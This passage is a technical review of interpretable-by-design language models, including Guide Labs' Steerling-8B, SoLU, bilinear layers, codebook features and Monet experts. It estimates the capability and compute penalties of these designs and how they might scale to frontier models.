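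### What the residual carries

The small penalty applies to a design with a residual, which lets through information that the named concepts don't explain. Madsen and colleagues trained two networks with 1.5 billion parameters, one with the residual and one without it. The network without it had a higher loss throughout training. It scored about 31 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, compared with 36 percent for the other. Guessing would score 25 percent, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the gain over chance. The researchers kept the residual, partly because they did not know how this penalty would change with scale.

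Guide Labs' earlier announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), was more favourable, reporting that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because Steerling-8B was trained with a residual, whereas the other network had to learn without one. The random zeroing during training had also prepared Steerling-8B for a weakened residual. Still, multiple-choice benchmarks can miss a decline in quality that would show up in the prediction loss or in generated text.

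To measure how much the output depends on concepts, Madsen and colleagues take the three parts of each token's score and calculate the share

$$\frac{|s_k| + |s_u|}{|s_k| + |s_u| + |s_\varepsilon|}.$$

This measure was 0.876 for Steerling-8B before instruction tuning and 0.893 after. It is easy to misread because it includes the unknown concepts, which have no human labels during training and outnumber the labelled ones three to one. It also uses absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count in full. If the known concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 0.95, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

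Making the model readable takes compute even inside the module. Compressing the vectors of the unknown concepts made the matrix about 15 times smaller at the scale of Steerling-8B. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, compression did not reduce capability, but it lowered the share of the prediction that passed through concepts from about 0.90 to 0.80.

### Whether larger networks are easier to read

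Guide Labs' most surprising claim is that its networks become more interpretable as they grow. Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures in the scaling experiment and fitted two laws to each, one that depends only on compute and one that depends separately on network size and the amount of text. They then used both laws to predict the four measures for Steerling-8B.

| Measure | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Steerling-8B |
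|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of output from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their names (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four improved with compute for both backbones. A larger network mainly helped detect concepts and keep the two groups apart, while more training text mainly helped the concepts match their names. In OpenAI's sparse networks, more text had made circuits larger, so whether more text helps depends on what a developer means by interpretable.

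Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the overlap in Steerling-8B was better than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction from compute. The law with separate terms for size and text explained more of the variation among small networks, and the overlap was two and a half times worse than that law predicted. Instruction tuning raised the overlap further, to 2.86.

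The detection loss is low partly because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. On held-out text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 8 in 33,732, would already have a loss of about 0.0023. A better sign is the AUC of 96.2 percent that Guide Labs reports for Steerling-8B's detection of known concepts. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a case where the concept is present above one where it is absent. But in the 2025 experiment, Ismail and colleagues found that a similar measure stayed flat as the networks grew.

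Training pushes three of the four measures toward better values, so their improvement mainly shows that larger networks meet their training goals better. The match between concepts and names is a more independent measure, because no loss rewards it directly. The language model Mistral Small judged that match by reading the tokens each concept promotes most. But Mistral Small had also named the concepts, so it may have rated its own names too favorably.

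### Whether the concepts cause the output

An online forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that rewarding the network for matching labelled concepts could make it appear interpretable while those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", meaning training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Its author also doubts the company's claims and compares the module to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer.

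The objection fails for the last step, because raising the strength of one concept while leaving the other parts alone changes the scores by exactly the amount that the explanation gives. The objection has more force for the backbone, which is an ordinary transformer with the same polysemantic neurons and superposition as any other. The backbone has largely determined the token by the time the module reads the hidden state, and the concepts do not explain how.

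A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues call this leakage and give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The explanation would correctly show how much "sports" affected the output, but a reader would not know that gender was involved. Using the correct labels early in training is meant to reduce leakage, though none of the four measures tests for it directly.

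The split into concepts is also not unique. Nearly 135,000 concept vectors in a space with a few thousand dimensions must overlap, so many different combinations of concepts could add up to the same hidden state. The explanation contains only the combination that the two heads produced. Madsen and colleagues argue that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector, but having separate vectors does not prevent this overlap.

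Steering experiments give some evidence of how much the concepts influence the model's internal computation. To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, the researchers add the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers of the backbone. They tested this on 72 concepts after pretraining and had a language model score the results from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for naming and describing the concept in the prompt. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered.

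Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to such changes. The training had almost no effect on its benchmark scores and raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Combined into a single number, these were about equal to prompting's score before the extra training. Steering may still be useful where a prompt is unreliable, but these results do not show that a concept module gives better control than prompting.

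All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, which has built a commercial platform around Steerling-8B and benefits if customers believe that interpretability reduces performance only slightly. The company has released the model's weights, so outsiders can check what the concepts do in the finished model, but they would have to repeat the training runs with and without the module to check the capability penalty.

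## Changing the units inside the layers

Guide Labs leaves the transformer's layers unchanged, but other researchers have modified them, usually one type of component at a time: the function a neuron applies, the vectors passed between layers, the grouping of neurons, or the links between positions in the text. These constraints are milder than setting nearly all weights to zero, and their measured penalties are far below OpenAI's factor of 100 to 1000.

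### Making neurons compete

An ordinary neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own input and ignores its neighbours. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper from Anthropic that came before the group's work on toy networks, tried a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, turns the input $x_i$ of neuron $i$ into

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

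The fractions add up to one across the layer, so a neuron with a large input gets most of the total and the others get little. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) pass through almost unchanged, while inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) each shrink to a quarter. This weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron, so training should tend to give features their own neurons.

In preliminary experiments, networks using SoLU alone performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger networks. To match an ordinary network trained on the same text, a SoLU network would need about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters, which would increase compute by roughly the same factor. The greater loss in larger networks is consistent with the capacity argument, which implies that removing superposition should reduce performance more as networks grow.

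Elhage and colleagues then followed the SoLU with layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a fixed average and spread. This removed the penalty. They trained pairs of networks, one SoLU and one ordinary, from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, with the same settings within each pair. Each SoLU network performed like an ordinary one between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger, a difference usually within 0.01 nats. At 50 billion parameters, the SoLU network matched an ordinary one 1 percent larger. SoLU networks trained less than 1 percent slower, so the comparison is close to one at equal compute. They had not tuned the settings for SoLU, so if anything the comparison favours the ordinary networks.

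But the normalization also weakens the constraint. Its output does not change when every entry of a vector is multiplied by the same number, so it cancels the denominator in the formula above and restores vectors that SoLU had shrunk. The network can store extra features as small activations spread over many neurons, and the normalization makes them large enough for later layers to use. To look for such features, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalization, many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The test was informal and not blinded, but the difference was large.

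Elhage and colleagues regard the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that networks benefit from superposition. They also warn that anyone who looks only at the SoLU activations could miss the hidden features and wrongly believe they understand the whole layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress features, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example with sparse weights.

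SoLU made the strongest activations easier to interpret. Evaluators read text that strongly activated a neuron and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of those activations, without knowing which network the neuron came from. In networks with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the largest network, which had 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent. Since the evaluators saw only 60 neurons from each network, that gap amounts to about five neurons and could be chance. The researchers later lost confidence in the test because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active.

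Networks with equal loss can also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) used a simple linear connection to join parts of SoLU networks to parts of networks with the common GeLU function. Connecting the earlier layers of a SoLU network to the later layers of a GeLU network gave a higher loss than the reverse. Standard benchmarks did not readily reveal this difference, so a network that matches its baseline's scores may still represent less information in some layers.

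### Making the arithmetic easier to analyse

A different approach leaves the features alone and simplifies the calculation that combines them. Many current transformers use gated layers, which compute two weighted sums for each unit, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply the results. A bilinear layer omits the nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that each of its units then computes only a product of two sums, $(a^\top x)(b^\top x)$. Any output of the layer is a combination of such products, so researchers can write it as

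$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2,$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights, and $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each term depends on one direction in the input and does not interact with the others. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few directions explain most of the output, and researchers can find them without running the network on any text.

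A product can also express an interaction between inputs, which an additive model cannot. If $x_1$ records the word "not" and $x_2$ the word "good", the product $x_1x_2$ is nonzero only when both words are present. In the form above, this product is $\frac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \frac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$. Pearce and colleagues found a small language-model circuit of this kind that reverses the sentiment of the next token when the current token is a negation.

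They measured the penalty by training 6-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. The baseline used SwiGLU, a gated layer common in recent language models. With the same amount of training text, the bilinear network reached a loss of 1.337 nats and the baseline reached 1.321. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. The researchers conclude that bilinear layers need slightly more data but no more compute.

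That conclusion depends on whether developers measure compute in FLOPs or training time. The nonlinear function adds very little arithmetic to the surrounding matrix multiplications, so the two networks use nearly the same number of FLOPs per token. The baseline reached the bilinear network's final loss with 6 percent less training, which implies a compute multiplier of about 1.06 in FLOPs. In training time, the multiplier is close to 1 only because the bilinear code ran faster, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient implementation may change this. A frontier developer would probably already have optimized its code, so 1.06 is the safer estimate. The researchers report similar results at the other sizes they tried but give losses only for this one.

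A penalty of 6 percent would be very small, but the constraint also does little to make features readable. Each unit still receives overlapping features from the hidden state. The researchers had to identify the language model's features with sparse autoencoders, a post-hoc method that also works on ordinary networks, before they could study it. Bilinear layers then help explain how the network computes one feature from others. How good that explanation looks depends on the autoencoder. In one test, the researchers approximated each feature with two eigenvectors. The approximations' average correlation with the true activations was 0.17 for a briefly trained autoencoder and 0.59 for one trained 16 times longer, although the two autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations about equally well.

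### Limiting what passes between layers

Codebook features constrain the network much more. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced the vectors inside a transformer with sums of a few vectors from a fixed list of learned vectors, called codes. At each point where they applied the method, the network compares its activation vector with about 10,000 codes and passes on only the sum of the $k$ most similar. Each code is either on or off, so features can't be hidden in weak activations as they could with SoLU.

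Codebooks greatly reduce how much information can pass. Eight codes chosen from 10,000 can carry 91 bits and 100 codes can carry 804, while an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can carry 16,384. Tamkin and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Wikipedia articles with and without codebooks. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually on much less text than in the original training.

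| Network after fine-tuning | Loss (nats) | Increase over the 410M baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | – |
| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 0.14 |
| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 0.33 |
| 410M, 16 groups of 64 codes after each layer of neurons | 2.57 | 0.16 |
| 410M, 100 codes after each layer of neurons | 3.03 | 0.62 |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 0.31 |

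The penalty falls as more codes are allowed. With eight codes per attention head, the version the researchers analysed in most detail, the network performs about as well as an ordinary one 2.6 times smaller. The codebook network also generated text more slowly, at 49 percent of the original's speed with a fast method for finding the closest codes and 31 percent without it. If generation time is roughly proportional to size, a codebook network would take about five times as long as the plain 160-million-parameter network to produce text of the same quality. Tamkin and colleagues expect better software to narrow the speed gap.

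A second experiment shows the same trade-off where the researchers knew every feature in advance. They generated sequences from a simple machine with 100 states and trained small transformers to predict them. An ordinary network produced valid transitions 96.8 percent of the time. With codebooks throughout the network, the figure was 63.7 percent with one active code, 91.5 percent with 16 and 95.8 percent with 128. The network with one active code was the easiest to read. Some of its codes each identified a particular state, with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best matching neurons. Activating a state's code made the network predict as if the machine were in that state. To read the network with 128 active codes, someone would have to work out what each combination means.

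### Dividing the network into experts

Mixture-of-experts networks offer another way to separate features, because a feature that few tokens need can have its own block of neurons, called an expert. Ordinary designs have too few experts for this. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) is a transformer with 262,144 experts in every layer. To save memory, it stores 512 versions of each half of an expert and combines them to form the 512 × 512 experts. The number of parameters therefore grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

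The researchers trained networks of three sizes on 100 billion tokens and compared them with ordinary transformers using the LLaMA architecture. They tried two ways of cutting an expert in half, and the vertical cut, which gives each half some of the expert's neurons, worked better. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

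| Ordinary network | Monet, vertical cut | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770M | 850M | 46.3 → 45.3 | 49.2 → 48.5 |
| 1.3B | 1.4B | 48.4 → 47.8 | 51.8 → 51.0 |
| 3.8B | 4.1B | 52.0 → 51.1 | 56.7 → 55.0 |

These gaps are small, but so are the gains from making an ordinary network larger. Going from 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters raised the ordinary network's score by 3.6 points without examples and 4.9 with five. By interpolation, the largest Monet network performs like an ordinary one with 2.6 to 2.9 billion parameters, so it needs about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many parameters for the same score. The horizontal cut needs about 1.8 to 2.2 times as many. Benchmark averages are noisy, so these are rough estimates.

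Park and colleagues matched the networks approximately by total parameters, not by compute. The two ways of matching may differ little here, because Monet computes every half-expert for every token and then sets most of their contributions to zero. Monet therefore doesn't save arithmetic as an ordinary mixture of experts does. For a developer already using an ordinary mixture of experts, the performance penalty of switching to Monet would probably be larger than the table shows.

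The evidence that individual experts are readable is also mixed. Park and colleagues describe one expert as responding to chemical compounds, and its strongest examples include SO₂ and formulas similar to that of hypochlorous acid. But those examples also include "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be the names of recipes, so the expert may respond to letters in formulas of any kind.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) takes a less extreme approach. Its model, MoE-X, has eight experts per layer, two of which are active at a time. The paper reports more readable neurons than in either a dense GPT-2 or a standard mixture of experts with the same number of active parameters. In the main comparison, the dense network has 4,096 neurons per layer, and MoE-X's two active experts have 2,048 each. All eight experts together have 16,384, so matching active parameters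 gives MoE-X four times as many neurons as the dense network in which to separate features. The standard mixture of experts has the same advantage, so it is the better baseline for measuring the performance cost of interpretability.

Ordinary mixtures of experts may already be more readable than dense networks, even without constraints added to make them readable. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested how well simple classifiers could detect concepts from a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, classifiers that used a single neuron often did nearly as well as possible, while in dense models they often needed many. Mankash and colleagues had found that a standard mixture of experts scored lower on readability than a dense network. However, they scored the entries of a layer's output, where contributions from different experts mix, whereas *The Expert Strikes Back* examined neurons inside the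 experts. If both results hold, a design that developers chose for efficiency has also given them some readability inside the experts, but not in the layer's output.

### Starting from a trained network

Fine-tuning can add codebook features, or several milder constraints, to an ordinary network. Pearce and colleagues used it to convert TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear layers. TinyLlama's gated layers use the function $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always one half, so the function becomes linear and the layer bilinear. They lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens, then trained on 280 million more. The loss ended about 0.05 nats above that of a copy fine-tuned on the same text without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

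Researchers have also removed layer normalization from GPT-2 models. Normalization complicates analysis because it divides each hidden state by a number that depends on the entire vector, so the effect of one feature depends on all the others. They replaced the normalization layers one at a time with linear operations that initially approximate them, and fine-tuned the network on a small fraction of its training text after each replacement. Linear operations are much easier to trace, and the networks still work after the change.

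Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead removed most of the links through which attention moves information between tokens. They added a gate to every link, which is either open or closed, and trained the network to

$$\text{minimize the expected number of open gates, subject to } \mathcal{L} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest prediction loss they would accept. During training, the pressure to close gates rises while the loss is below the limit and falls when it is above.

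For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the original loss was 3.48 nats and the researchers set the limit at 3.50. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 2.25 and 2.29. Both networks ended within 0.01 nats of their limits, with 0.22 and 0.44 percent of the links open. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The researchers say the method retains the original loss, but on Madsen and colleagues' floorless curve, lowering the loss from 2.29 to 2.25 takes about 1.3 times the compute.

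The difference between the two models doesn't show how the penalty changes with scale, because Draye and colleagues chose both limits in advance. To measure that, they would have to fix the share of open links and record the loss at each size. They also trained on short passages of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Predictions in long documents depend more on distant tokens, so the same sparsity might reduce capability more there.

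Converting a trained network takes little extra compute, because almost all the compute has already gone into training the ordinary network. TinyLlama had trained on 3 trillion tokens, so the 400 million used in the conversion added about 0.013 percent to the total. But the converted model still performs worse than the original. If the baseline's loss was about 2.4 nats, a gap of 0.05 would correspond to a compute multiplier of 1.4 on the floorless curve. To get a readable model as capable as the original, the developer would have to pretrain a larger model and convert that.

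The second is that training without the constraint has already found the network's features, so fine-tuning only has to rearrange them. Tamkin and colleagues' 24-layer codebook network predicted 46 percent of tokens correctly when it started from the trained model and 39 percent when it started from random weights. This gap overstates the benefit of learning without the constraint first, because the network that started from random weights never saw the original model's pretraining text. OpenAI's sparse networks also start dense, which is another sign that constraints can make good solutions harder to find from scratch.

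Fine-tuning makes the choice of baseline more important too. In another of Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, a small story-writing model had a loss of 1.66 nats after fine-tuning with codebooks and 1.57 after fine-tuning without them, so the codebooks raised the loss by 0.09. Comparing the codebook model with the original model, which had a loss of 1.82, would hide this increase because fine-tuning itself lowered the loss.

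A developer could avoid the capability penalty by continuing to sell the original model and studying a readable copy, but findings about the copy might not apply to the original if the two work differently. In ordinary GPT-2 models, for example, the vector for the first token becomes far larger than the others in certain layers, a pattern connected with attention heads' tendency to focus on that token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that this growth disappears when normalization is removed.

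### What the penalties have in common

The table lists the constraints for which researchers have measured a gap.

| Constraint | Largest scale tested | Measured penalty | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU without extra normalization | Sizes not listed | Like a network 30–50% smaller | Ordinary networks of the same size |
| SoLU with extra normalization | 50B | Like a network within 5% of the same size | Same size and settings, nearly equal compute |
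| Bilinear layers, trained from scratch | 30M | 0.016 nats; 0.001 at equal time | SwiGLU on the same text |
| Bilinear layers, by fine-tuning | 1.1B | About 0.05 nats | Same model fine-tuned on the same text |
| Codebooks on attention heads | 410M | 0.14–0.33 nats | Same model fine-tuned without codebooks; compute not matched |
| Codebooks after layers of neurons | 410M | 0.16–0.62 nats | The same |
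| Monet, vertical cut | 4.1B | 0.9 points; 1.7 with five examples | Dense 3.8B network on the same text; compute not matched |
| Sparse attention after training | 7B | 0.04 nats, chosen in advance | The original model |

The comparisons differ too much for an exact ranking, but they suggest that the performance penalty depends on how much useful information a constraint blocks. Bilinear layers change the calculation without limiting what the hidden state can hold, and they reduce performance only slightly. Codebooks with few codes sharply limit what it can hold and reduce performance the most. SoLU is the clearest case because the same constraint had a large penalty when it suppressed shared features and none when normalization let them back in. Guide Labs' residual has a role similar to that of normalization in SoLU.

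The number of parts that a constraint removes is a much poorer guide to how much performance the network loses. Draye and colleagues closed more than 99 percent of attention links with a smaller rise in loss than codebooks caused, presumably because most of those links carried little the network needed. Where ordinary training leaves redundant structure, a constraint may therefore make the network somewhat more readable with little loss in performance. Once that structure is gone, a stricter constraint has to remove information that the network uses.

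The table gives little evidence about scale because only SoLU and Monet have results for the same design at several sizes. Monet's gap without examples stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points over a fivefold range of network sizes, while its gap with five examples was largest in the largest network. SoLU with normalization had almost no penalty from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, but most of its benefit to readability had disappeared by 50 billion. Making neurons in a network of that size as readable as those in the smaller ones would require a stronger constraint, and nobody has measured how much that would reduce performance.

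## What the measured trends imply at frontier scale

Nobody has trained an interpretable-by-design network with anything close to the compute of the largest commercial models, so every estimate of the penalty at that scale is an extrapolation. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs. The research organization Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known and estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly 6,600 times as much as Steerling-8B.

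### How far the extrapolation reaches

The gap to frontier scale is far wider for measurements of the penalty itself, because Steerling-8B has no dense baseline. Madsen and colleagues compared interpretable networks directly with ordinary ones, but they trained the ordinary networks with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs. Grok 4 used about 5 million times as much compute.

Over that distance, even a tiny error in a fitted slope matters. Suppose the baseline's loss exponent is −0.060 and the constrained network's is −0.058. The difference is no larger than the margin of error on the baseline's exponent alone, so an experiment of this size could easily miss it. On the curve with no loss floor, this difference would still multiply the compute penalty by 1.7 between 10²⁰ FLOPs and Grok 4's scale. If a constraint removed superposition and the theory of how superposition affects scaling is right, the penalty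 would grow more than 2,000-fold over the same range.

The Grok 4 estimate is more than a year old. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, already cited it in September 2025. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026, although it estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs.

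Developers often keep training compute secret, so the estimates are rough. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but labels the number "speculative" and considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ plausible. The factor of 6,600 is therefore best read as several thousand, and it is probably larger by now.

Loss curves also can't predict whether a training recipe will keep working. Madsen and colleagues tested their design choices on a network with 1.5 billion parameters, where a schedule that masked more and more of the text gave a slightly lower loss than uniform masking. In Steerling-8B's much longer run, the same schedule caused the late drop in the MMLU score. The overlap between known and unknown concepts also rose sharply in the last third of that run, which the small tests had not shown. Both problems appeared when compute increased only a few hundred times.

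### Why a fixed library becomes cheap, and when it does not

The best argument for a shrinking penalty concerns the concept module's arithmetic. Dividing the module's training compute per token by the backbone's gives the overhead

$$\rho = \frac{12dn + 12dR + 6Rm}{6P + 12LdN}.$$

As before, $d$ is the width, $L$ the number of layers, $P$ the number of backbone parameters and $N$ the length of the text. The module has $n$ labelled concepts and $m$ unlabelled ones, compressed to rank $R$. The term $12dn$ makes up about nine tenths of the numerator in Steerling-8B, and $6P$ makes up a similar share of the denominator. Since $P$ is about $15Ld^2$ in that model,

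$$\rho \approx \frac{12dn}{90Ld^2} = \frac{2n}{15Ld}.$$

With a fixed library, the overhead is inversely proportional to width times depth. For Steerling-8B, which has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the full formula gives an overhead of 3.4 percent. A network four times as wide and four times as deep would have about 512 billion parameters and an overhead of 0.2 percent.

This conclusion assumes that 33,732 labelled concepts are enough for a network 64 times larger, but Madsen and colleagues hope to expand the library. The table applies the full formula to the larger network, with three unlabelled concepts for each labelled one.

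| How the library grows | Labelled concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Extra compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 34,000 | 101,000 | 0.2% |
| With width | 135,000 | 405,000 | 0.9% |
| With width times depth | 540,000 | 1.6 million | 3.4% |
| With the number of parameters | 2.2 million | 6.5 million | 13.7% |

The relative overhead stays constant with scale when the library grows in proportion to width times depth, which is proportional to $P^{2/3}$ if width and depth increase together. The overhead falls if the library grows more slowly than that and rises if it grows faster.

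How fast the library should grow depends on how many features a larger network learns. Suppose a network learns $F$ features whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank. Covering a fraction $f$ of all feature occurrences then takes roughly $F^f$ concepts. If $F$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the overhead stays level or falls as long as the library covers no more than two thirds of the occurrences. Keeping 90 percent covered would raise the overhead from 3.4 to about 9 percent in the larger network. These assumptions are crude, but under them the overhead of even a growing library remains tolerable in a dense network.

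Mixture-of-experts networks are less favourable because the module scores every concept for every token, while the backbone uses only a few of its experts. In a network with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, a width of 8,192 and 64 layers, a fixed library would add 1.3 percent to compute. If the library grew in proportion to total parameters, the module would need 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the network. A developer could perhaps avoid this by scoring only a relevant subset of concepts for each token, which would make the module a mixture of experts too.

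This arithmetic leaves out the other possible source of a penalty, the effect of the concept losses on what the backbone learns. Results from small networks are also weak evidence of how large a concept library a big network could use. At 1.5 billion parameters, raising the number of unlabelled concepts from three times to five times the number of labelled ones brought no measurable benefit.

### Comparing penalties at equal interpretability

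A developer who wants a larger model to be as readable as a smaller one needs to know how the penalty changes while interpretability stays constant. Most experiments instead hold the size of the constraint constant. If $m$ now stands for the compute multiplier and $I$ for some measure of interpretability, the two trends are related by

$$\frac{d\ln m}{d\ln C} = \frac{\partial \ln m}{\partial \ln C} + \frac{\partial \ln m}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{dI}{d\ln C}.$$

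The left side is the trend the experiment measures, and the first term on the right is the trend the developer needs. Greater interpretability usually comes with a larger penalty, so $\partial \ln m/\partial I$ is positive. If a constraint of fixed size makes a smaller fraction of the network readable as the network grows, $I$ falls with scale and the last term is negative. The measured multiplier could then shrink even though the penalty for a given level of interpretability was growing.

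Guide Labs' fixed library may have this problem. The smallest network in the scaling experiment has 105 labelled concepts for each dimension of its hidden state, Steerling-8B has about 8, and a network with a width of 16,384 would have 2. The same concepts should be easier to fit into more dimensions, and Guide Labs suggests this may be why larger networks detect and separate concepts better. But the test covers the same 33,732 concepts at every size, so it cannot measure what else a larger network has learned.

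One of the company's measures, the share of the output that passes through concepts, rose with compute, whereas shrinking coverage should have lowered it. But this share includes concepts with and without human labels, so it could have risen while the labelled part fell. Reporting the labelled share separately at each model size would show whether that happened.

For OpenAI's sparse networks, the correction has the opposite sign, because a trend measured at fixed $L_0$ (the number of nonzero weights) would exaggerate how quickly the penalty grows. When Gao and colleagues widened a network without adding nonzero weights, its circuits became smaller, so interpretability rose with scale. A developer who wanted only the original level of interpretability could have allowed more nonzero weights and obtained a lower loss.

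But $L_0$ could not stay fixed all the way to the frontier. In a network with 512 billion weights, of which 30 million are nonzero, recording the position and value of each nonzero weight takes at most about 55 bits, or 1.7 billion bits in total. A dense network of the same size with 16-bit weights can store about 5,000 times as many bits. The sparse network would almost certainly have a higher loss floor, so $L_0$ has to grow past the size at which Gao and colleagues already struggle to keep networks interpretable.

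The choice of tasks raises a similar problem, because the 20 tasks that Gao and colleagues used to measure circuit size do not get harder as networks become more capable. A better network should not need a larger circuit to close a quotation mark, but it can also do things that a smaller one cannot, and the average leaves those behaviours out. Circuits for the 20 tasks could therefore shrink while the typical circuit across everything the network does grows. A fairer test would compare circuit sizes on the hardest tasks that each network can perform with some fixed reliability.

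### Parts of frontier training that remain untested

Madsen and colleagues conclude that their scaling laws suggest a frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible, including one that acts as an agent. Their experiments, like the other studies of interpretable-by-design networks, leave out much of what developers now do to build frontier models. As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured the performance penalty under any of the conditions in this table.

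| Condition at the frontier | Closest test so far |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Steerling-8B, whose training ended with supervised fine-tuning on example answers |
| Long tasks that use tools | Steerling-8B, fine-tuned on a version of its instruction data without tools |
| Long context | Steerling-8B, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens |
| Very large mixtures of experts | Monet, with 4.1 billion parameters; Gao and colleagues only propose a weight-sparse version |

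An interpretability constraint could cause a serious penalty that barely shows in pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a constraint halves the probability that the model writes a correct solution of 2,000 tokens. This adds 0.69 nats to the solution's total loss, or 0.00035 nats per token, which is far too little to notice in a loss curve. Yet the developer would have to sample twice as many attempts, on average, to find the first success to reinforce.

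Long tasks also magnify small differences in per-step accuracy. A model that gets each of 100 independent steps right with probability 0.99 completes the whole task 37 percent of the time, but lowering that probability to 0.985 cuts the success rate to 22 percent. This change raises the loss on the token that decides each step by just 0.005 nats, and average loss barely moves if only one token in 50 is decisive. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which would reduce the effect, but an interpretability constraint might also weaken that ability.

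Mechanisms that are readable because they are simple may fail on long contexts. The circuit in OpenAI's sparse network that counts brackets by averaging, for example, fails on long lists. A more capable network presumably needs a better method, which could require a larger circuit. The compute a concept module adds, at least, should not be an obstacle, because attention takes up a larger share of the total as the text gets longer.

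Later training can also change how interpretable a network is. In Steerling-8B, the overlap between known and unknown concepts nearly doubled during instruction tuning, even though the researchers kept the interpretability losses on. They suggest that the concepts in an assistant's answer may differ sharply from those in the user's message, whereas neighbouring passages of ordinary text tend to share concepts. Reinforcement learning would probably make interpretability harder to preserve. The model generates its own training text, so a labelling model would have to tag new text throughout the run, and a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep a concept's meaning close to its name.

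Madsen and colleagues propose writing rewards in terms of concepts, so that training also shapes which concepts the model uses to decide. This might preserve the concepts' role in the computation, but it would also train the model on the signals people use to inspect it, which the forum post about Steerling-8B warned against.

### Whether complex behaviour has a simple description

Even unlimited compute may not make a capable network fully readable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They expect that even under optimistic assumptions their method would produce extremely large circuits for such tasks, and that people might need automated tools to understand them.

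Circuits in sparse networks become harder to read well before that point. To track whether a variable is a set or a string, a sparse network copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, then uses the name to look up the type later. The researchers identified these two steps but describe the computation as only partly interpretable. In other circuits, how strongly a unit activates carries information as well as whether it is active, so a full explanation has to account for both.

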